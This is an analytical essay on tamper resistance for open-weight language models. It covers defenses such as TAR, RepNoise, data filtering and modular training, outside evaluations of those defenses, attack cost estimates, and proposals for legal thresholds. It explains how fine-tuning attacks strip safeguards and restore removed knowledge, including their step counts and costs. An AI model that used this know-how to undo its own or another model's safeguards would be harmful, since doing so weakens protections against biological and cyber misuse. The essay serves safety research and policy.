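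They tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. Some of these attacks had beaten earlier versions of TAR. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. The last column gives accuracy on general knowledge questions outside the dangerous subject, first without TAR and then with it.

| Subject | No defense | Best of four other methods, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge |
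|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The other methods lost most of their effect under attack, while TAR kept scores fairly close to guessing. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points on average, which few developers would accept in a product. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful requests, against 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. It was also weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning not used in its training. Tamirisa and colleagues thought they could fix such gaps one by one, but a publisher can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

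A related idea is to make tampering ruin the model. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful use is slow and expensive. The developer has to define the harmful use in advance and have data representing it, so the method does not protect against misuses that nobody foresaw. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents a version called SEAM. Its training objective links harmful and ordinary learning, so that teaching the model to comply with harmful requests also damages its general ability and leaves the attacker with a model of little use. The paper leaves open how well this works against attackers who know about the defense and train specifically to preserve the model's abilities.

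### What other researchers found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two of these defenses, TAR and the earlier RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. For RepNoise, Qi, Wei and colleagues used the model, code and settings from the original study but let the order of the training examples vary at random, and they ran each attack five times. At two of the attack settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 after the same attack.

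TAR had the same problem. Running the same attack with different software, or slightly rewording the test prompt, could also change the results drastically. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best outcome, so a defense that usually holds isn't enough. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in one version of their paper that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps, but in another they claimed only hundreds.

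Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defenses may make tampering harder in some cases, but they want developers to make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar result in a broader test of 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama 3. They also applied seven published defenses to three models with 8 billion weights each. On the two chat models, four of the defenses left the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on a general knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the weakened models still gave mostly harmful answers after tampering. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model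 and had no effect on the other two.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of the defenses against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One defense, Booster, then cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped a Llama model much less. At full strength, the attack still brought every model to 0.82 or higher. These defenses may therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples it missed, but they won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

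This gap between claims and outside tests is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred. The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can undo current methods of this type in minutes with dozens of examples.

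### Why rankings disagree

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that testers should watch a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. At each check they multiplied safety, the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong, by capability, its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up this product over the whole attack:

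TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Here, t is the number of steps so far. The table shows five of the eleven models, including all three with added defenses. The second defense, representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking), scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Latent adversarial training disturbs that activity during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway.

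| Model | Defense | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

TAR ranked last of the eleven. (The paper's text gives its score as 0.161, which would still be last.) The TAR model got nearly all the dangerous questions wrong, but also most of the harmless ones.

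Yet in Hossain and colleagues' tests of the five hardened Llamas, TAR clearly reduced the worst-case harmfulness score, by 0.12. The results differ because the two studies treat ability lost before an attack differently. Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability an attack could destroy, but measured that loss from the hardened model's own starting score. TAR started at 18% on their general test, compared with about 45% for undefended Llama 3, although 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format. Dahlgren and Muhamed count this earlier loss in full. That seems the better choice, since otherwise a model with random weights would count as perfectly tamper-resistant.

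TRI gives a better score to a model that knows little biology, whatever the reason, and Phi-3 Mini ranked first with no special defense. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may explain this. They used only 100 questions per test, so the gap of 0.005 between the best defended Llama and the undefended one means very little, especially as the two started from different versions of Llama. Because TRI averages over the attack, it also gives credit for delay. That is reasonable if every misuser has to repeat the work, but once one person has finished the 500 steps, others can download the result.

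### Keeping the knowledge out

All the defenses above start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the material before training. The work was a collaboration between the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but only on the text that remains after the developer removes what was flagged as dangerous.

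The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searched the whole training set for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents decided which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8.4% of the main training set, including many harmless ones.

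O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They noticed that a model could get 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by picking the longest answer. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test that didn't show the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in general abilities.

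To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models protected by the best defenses added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its discharge letters therefore won't restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

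Ten thousand steps is still a small budget, though. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards instead, so no defense can raise the cost of an attack above the cost of training a new model. The attack's 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the number O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on, so the test covered only the low end of the range of possible attack costs.

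O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They think data is the real obstacle, because building the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but they also say that nobody understands well how much effort a good dataset takes or how much it helps.

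Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to prevent them from learning about medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered single words and word fragments instead of whole documents because a model can learn from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford kept each document in the training data but stopped the model from learning to predict the flagged words, and in some runs hid those words altogether.

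The study's largest word-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size. Word filtering also withstood fine-tuning ten times better than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, though some researchers had worried that a model must understand a danger before it can refuse to help with it. The trend is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

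Researchers have since bypassed several defenses of these kinds, including a self-destructing one that *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even the filtered models' advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear. The tenfold figure is best read as a result against the attacks O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they had warned that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

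The quality of the filter matters too. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found the filtering it tried on gpt-oss ineffective, and that developers rarely disclose how they filter data or how much they remove. The UK AI Security Institute still ranks control of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that have full access to the weights. The institute helped produce the main study supporting filtering, but Anthropic has separately reported that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

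### Why ignorance lasts longer than concealment

Training a model to withhold knowledge leaves that knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper to expose all of them at once. That is how fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

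Suppose a dangerous task requires 1,000 separate facts. If the model knows them all but refuses to state them, training it on a handful of examples may stop the refusals and make all 1,000 facts available. If the model never learned them, ten examples teach it perhaps ten facts, and the attacker has to find, check and supply the other 990, which takes expertise as well as computing power. Someone who already has that material also gains less from the model. The example exaggerates the contrast, because a capable model can work out some missing facts from the ones it knows. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, since dangerous abilities might emerge from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless.

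Filtering information out of a model's training data doesn't stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using such passages, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

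The researchers point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it without the model's help, so the added risk may be small. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan. A search engine doesn't do that, and the 2025 experiment didn't test for it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

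### Storing the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology for trusted laboratories and another without it for the public, but each version would need its own expensive training run. Modular training is meant to produce both versions from a single run by storing the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

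The idea goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls which weights each training example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies it by reserving a group of weights, the only ones that can change when the model trains on dangerous text. When the model trains on ordinary text, the developer temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

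In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, presented a version called GRAM. Most of them work at the company AE Studio and two work at Anthropic, which also supplied computing. GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is then

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

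Each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. On virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The module always learns from the text, and in the main experiment the core learned from it half the time. Letting the core learn more improves the full model's performance on virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core when the developer removes the module. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes active so that the core works equally well with or without one.

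Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Removing a subject's module had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, and training cost a fifth as much for five versions of the model. Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that an older method had tried to erase after training, but much less of the knowledge removed with GRAM. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion weights, and the removed knowledge became harder to restore as the models grew.

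GRAM has a practical advantage over filtering when the developer's labels are incomplete. If a filter misses half the dangerous text, the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, what the model learns from unlabelled virology text seems to end up mostly in the virology module, because that module is already specialized. With half the labels missing, a GRAM model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as a full model would after 60% of its training. The figure for filtering was 85%. Both figures are high, partly because small models learn mostly general language patterns, which help with any subject.

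The test of tamper resistance was also mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation, or whether it would hold in the largest models. They mainly measured prediction error, which doesn't directly show whether a model can help someone carry out a task. If GRAM does work at full scale, it would suit open-weight releases well, though the developer would still have to guard the complete version against theft.

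### Hazards that filtering can't reach

Filtering suits hazards that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Casper and colleagues report that it has failed to give lasting protection against toxic language, willingness to answer harmful requests and, in one study, niche scientific topics. A model doesn't need specialized facts to be abusive, and it can learn an abusive tone from ordinary text.

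Hacking is the most important gap in data filtering. To break into a network, a model has to read code, notice mistakes, and write and debug programs, as every competent programmer does. A security engineer looking for a flaw to fix may need almost the same help as a criminal looking for one to exploit. A developer could remove documents about attack software, but the model would still learn to program from the rest, and removing all the programming material would make it useless to most customers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills like these.

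The favorable cybersecurity results above don't settle that question. TAR lowered a model's score on WMDP's hacking questions to near chance, but those questions test knowledge, and Meta's results for Muse Spark showed that knowledge can be a poor guide to practical skill. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core's training data included general computer code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, which is weak evidence about whether it could still break into computer systems.

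Hacking ability also seems to come largely from general training, since extra training on hacking tasks barely improved gpt-oss in OpenAI's test. To show that its cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills will last, Moonshot would have to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and measure how quickly the skills return.

Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most of the leading open-weight models. They say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to tampering to meaningfully hinder misuse.

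## Could the law judge open-weight models by their tamper resistance?

A law could require an open-weight model to withstand a set amount of tampering, but none of the main proposals gives a figure. Lawmakers would have to choose which dangerous ability must stay out of a model, and how much money, data and skill an attacker may use to restore it. If they copied the long attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models, a pass would show only that an attacker needs more than about $100 of computing. Finding the right data would probably cost far more. A threshold would therefore only delay attackers, and the delay would be much longer in biology than in hacking.

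### Who has proposed what

Özcan and colleagues, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, come closest to asking for a mandatory threshold. They want standards to set clear thresholds for open release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Some weights might eventually go only to verified users with an approved purpose. Their longer report of July 2025, *Beyond the Binary*, calls for "enforceable" standards, with thresholds and test methods written by government AI safety institutes because formal standards bodies such as ISO move too slowly. It concludes that nobody should release a model that they can't release safely. On tamper resistance itself, though, they mainly ask developers, public funders and investors to pay for better methods, and they name TAR as a promising one despite its poor results in outside tests. They don't specify how much tampering a model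 should withstand.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, considers tamper resistance when it rates AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. One of the 37 indicators they used is whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. The experts decide how much each indicator counts, so this one may hardly affect a company's grade. For the previous edition, in winter 2025, the institute's staff wrote "No tamper-resistant safeguards" beside the open releases of all seven companies that had published model weights, including OpenAI and Google. The index puts public pressure on companies but has no legal force.

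Casper and colleagues want researchers to agree on tests and developers to adopt norms of transparent reporting. They don't ask for a tamper-resistance threshold. They read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six families' documentation mentioned curating training data for safety, mostly in a paragraph or less. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though Casper and colleagues note that developers may do such work without reporting it.

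Two developers of open-weight models have published their own approaches. Tse and colleagues, in a voluntary framework that Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, recommend testing how well safeguards survive every kind of alteration, including fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights and merging the model with another. In its highest-risk zone, the framework calls for withholding release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* takes the view that refusals are not a durable safeguard. Before publishing its model Inkling, the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The company judged the model by what it could do once altered rather than by how hard it was to alter, and called its approach "not a complete release standard".

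### What a standard would have to specify

An inspector can't apply a rule that requires only that a model resist tampering. The table shows what a usable standard for biology might contain. The figures are illustrative, and some come from the research in the previous section.

| What lawmakers must fix | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Ability to keep out | Hazardous biology knowledge, tested with 1,000 unpublished questions, four options each |
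| Attacker's data | 300 million tokens of specialist text |
| Attacker's compute and skill | A professional team using nine known methods, with 40 settings for each |
| Score that counts as recovery | More than 30% correct at any point in the attack (guessing gives 25%) |
| Permitted loss of ordinary ability | The defense may cost 2% compared with an undefended twin, and an attacked copy counts only if it keeps 90% |
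| Tester | A government institute or an independent auditor |
| Retest | After any material change to the model, and after any major new attack |

The ability a standard covers matters most, because it determines what an attacker needs. If the standard protects refusals, the attacker needs almost no data. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a safety-trained model produced the harmful examples that researchers then used to undo its safety training. A model can't supply knowledge it never learned, so if the standard instead requires that the model lack certain knowledge, an attacker at least has to find that knowledge elsewhere.

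Lawmakers also need a unit for the attacker's effort. The usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps, but a step can be any size. Dahlgren and Muhamed used at most 16,384 tokens per step (8 passages of 2,048 tokens), while O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,500. A model that survives 500 steps in one laboratory might therefore have faced half as much text as a model that survives 500 in another. Tokens and FLOP are better units. Zhang's written profile of the assumed attacker would be a reasonable legal requirement in itself, because it would stop a developer from choosing a weak attacker to test against. The table assumes a professional team because such a team can publish its altered copy for others to use.

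The recovery score must be based on enough questions to distinguish recovered knowledge from guessing. On 100 questions, the number Dahlgren and Muhamed used per test, a model that only guesses will usually score between about 17% and 33%, so a pass mark of 30% would mean little. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 22% to 28%. Running many attacks also raises the best score that guessing can produce. Nine methods with 40 settings each make 360 attacks, and if the results are independent, the best of 360 guessing models would score about 29% on 1,000 questions. The tester should therefore repeat the worst result on fresh questions before failing a model. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack. An attacker can stop at the most useful moment, so the tester should count the highest score during the attack, not the final one.

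Whether a model passes a tamper-resistance test can depend on how much of its ability the test allows an attack to destroy. When Hossain and colleagues raised their limit on lost ability from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two small Qwen models. A strict limit thus favors the publisher, since it excludes attacks that remove the safeguards but damage the model too much, even though some criminals would accept that damage.

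Someone also has to run the tests, and the leading open-weight publishers have little record of letting outsiders do so. The index's evidence, which runs to early June 2026, includes Zhipu's statement that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. The researchers found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Zhipu later let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. Illinois's audit rules could serve as a model for independence. From 2028, auditors there must have no financial interest in the developer, their payment must not depend on the result, and they must see unredacted documents. Auditors of tamper resistance would also need the weights and permission to attack them. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers still use legal terms or technical obstacles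 that hinder good-faith safety research.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training data, later training, design, tools or form of release changes materially. Their list doesn't include the discovery of a new attack method, the change most likely to make an old result wrong. Retesting after such a discovery would at least warn people who already have copies and help the regulator set the next threshold.

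### What a pass would buy

Suppose a model with 7 billion weights passes a tamper-resistance test after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. By the European Commission's rough formula, the attack takes 6 × 7 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A similar attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 processor-hours, or roughly 10^14 FLOP per second per processor. A well-tuned run might be four times as fast. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, the attack would cost between $26 and $105.

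The same attack costs more on larger models because processing each token uses more weights. The Inkling model has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion at a time (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). The last row is for a hypothetical model that uses about ten times as many weights at a time as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Weights in use | FLOP | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 billion | 1.3 × 10^19 | 9–35 | $26–$105 |
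| Inkling | 41 billion | 7.4 × 10^19 | 51–205 | $150–$620 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 | 130–520 | $390–$1,560 |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1,250–5,000 | $3,750–$15,000 |

These figures cover one successful run. An attacker who needs 20 attempts pays 20 times as much, and the largest models also take more skill to train. An attacker would need at least 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold K3.1 Pro, and more to train it. But $15,000 is a small sum for a criminal group, and only one group has to pay it.

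Lawmakers could require much more, for example that Inkling withstand an attack using 1% of the 45 trillion tokens in its original training. The attacker would then train on 450 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $230,000 to $920,000. A model that passed would resist most criminals, though not a government. But the attacker would need 1,500 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used, and would probably run out of useful writing about dangerous biology well before reaching the computing limit.

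Data may therefore be the larger cost. The WMDP questions and their documents cost over $200,000, about 1,900 times the highest computing bill for the small model and 13 times the highest bill for the hypothetical one. The comparison is rough because those documents were made for research, and an attacker might find cheaper ones. An attacker also has to pay for computing again with each new model but can reuse the data. The first group to assemble a good collection could restore the missing knowledge in many filtered models. If it published the collection, models that had already passed the standard would be protected by little more than the cost of computing. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data hinders attackers, so the most important number in the standard is unknown.

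### Arguments for a threshold

Anyone can modify a model once its weights are published. A tamper-resistance threshold measures how well the safeguards withstand such changes, so the result still holds after someone removes the model's refusals. The threshold would also reward the most effective methods. A cap on harmful answers gives a developer as much credit for superficial refusal training as for keeping dangerous biology out of the training data. In a tampering test, the refusals would fail within minutes, while the model trained on filtered data might pass.

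Casper and colleagues say private companies have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models, and researchers risk a lot of effort for little reward. If a company had to pass a tamper-resistance test before publishing a strong biology-capable model, it would have a commercial reason to pay for filtering. That is a good argument for the requirement, even if the first thresholds are crude.

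### Objections and replies

The benchmarks differ on which models are hard to tamper with. TAR, which the two main benchmarks rated differently, scored 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for general ability on Dahlgren and Muhamed's 0-to-1 scales, so its rank depends heavily on the weight given to each. Users of their formula can change those weights, and a regulator could turn a failure into a pass by changing them. Even tests of the same thing give different results. Changes in Hossain and colleagues' main measure of harmful answers had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other measures, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

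Regulators could reply that car-safety authorities also had to pick one crash test from several imperfect ones. A standard that covered only biological hazards would avoid part of the disagreement, because it would measure recovered biology knowledge directly and leave out refusals. Regulators would still need more evidence that models with high scores on the questions also give practical help. I expect a court would ask for that evidence before upholding a ban on publication.

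Attacks also improve and get cheaper after certification. If the cost of the largest attack above fell tenfold, roughly as much as the computing needed to remove refusals fell between 2022 and 2023, a model certified to resist $15,000 of tampering would resist only $1,500. Lawmakers can leave a safety margin, and expressing the budget in FLOP would at least protect the standard from falling prices for rented computing, but neither would protect it from a better method. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that tests of durability can mislead reviewers into trusting a safeguard too much, and they recommend reporting wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Under a legal threshold, that uncertainty should count against the publisher, because otherwise models would pass most easily under the weakest test.

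A developer can train its model against a published test, as TAR does with simulated attacks. A developer that filters its training data could remove only the topics that the test questions cover. Testers can reduce this gaming by keeping the questions private, changing them often and drawing the attacks at random from a large set. A developer that fails a secret test will want to know why, so the regulator could disclose the successful attack to it in confidence and use a different one next time.

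Testing would burden small developers most. The 360 attacks in the illustrative standard would use 108 billion tokens, which is 0.24% of the tokens used to train Thinking Machines' Inkling but almost 20% of the 550 billion used to train a model like O'Brien and colleagues'. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) asks researchers to record the burden of each test as well as its effectiveness, so that regulators can choose a lighter one that works equally well. Most small developers could also skip the test altogether. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, and safeguards don't need testing on a model that can't do anything dangerous without them.

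The objection that a standard may amount to a ban is harder to answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the Future of Life Institute's index penalizes open-source work. Mistral argues that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe is itself a risk. The complaint has some basis, because the index marks publishers down for lacking safeguards that no company had. But Mistral's point about controls applies only to honest businesses, since a criminal won't add them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more broadly that restricting access to weights may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect.

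Whether a tamper-resistance threshold amounts to a ban depends on the hazard. Developers have a plausible way to pass in biology. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings in particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data, though it accepts that a model with strong general reasoning might work some of them out. The dangerous skill in hacking is hard to separate from the ability to program, so a threshold strict enough to matter would block every capable open model. Lawmakers who want that result should argue for it openly as a limit on what models can do.

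### Buying time, and what disclosure would add

A threshold restores an outcome-based requirement, but only against a limited attacker. An inspector can check whether a model withstands a stated attack, and the developer can choose how to achieve that. Passing the test doesn't limit what people can eventually get from the model. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make the work sufficiently burdensome. Undoing refusals may take minutes. Restoring filtered biology knowledge may take the months or years a group needs to collect and check its material, but nobody has measured this.

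The delay is useful only if other people use it to prepare. Tse and colleagues judge acceptable risk partly by how well a society can withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable after hospitals have patched their systems or laboratories have tightened their screening of DNA orders. There is also no delay if attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model that was never put through the test, so a European or American threshold would protect little unless China adopted something similar.

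A disclosure-only law would not have to set a pass mark. It might require a publisher to report how much removed knowledge its model regained after 10 million, 100 million and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, how much ordinary ability it lost, and which attacks the testers tried. The publisher would report scores and token budgets but keep the attack data private. These results would show whether a defense fails gradually or all at once, which a single pass or fail would not show. Outsiders could also compare developers' claims, and a hospital could see whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the model it plans to use.

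Such a duty could start much sooner than a threshold, because it doesn't depend on agreement about how much resistance is enough. After a few years of reports, regulators would also have evidence that lawmakers now lack about which methods withstand attacks by outsiders and how quickly old results go out of date. Illinois's auditors could check the reports of companies that promise tampering tests in their safety frameworks. Without audits, developers could test against weak attacks and publish flattering figures, a form of what Casper and colleagues call "safety washing".

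Requiring companies to disclose tamper-resistance results wouldn't keep a dangerous model off the internet. A company could report that its model regained all of its removed capabilities after $100 of fine-tuning and publish the weights the same day.
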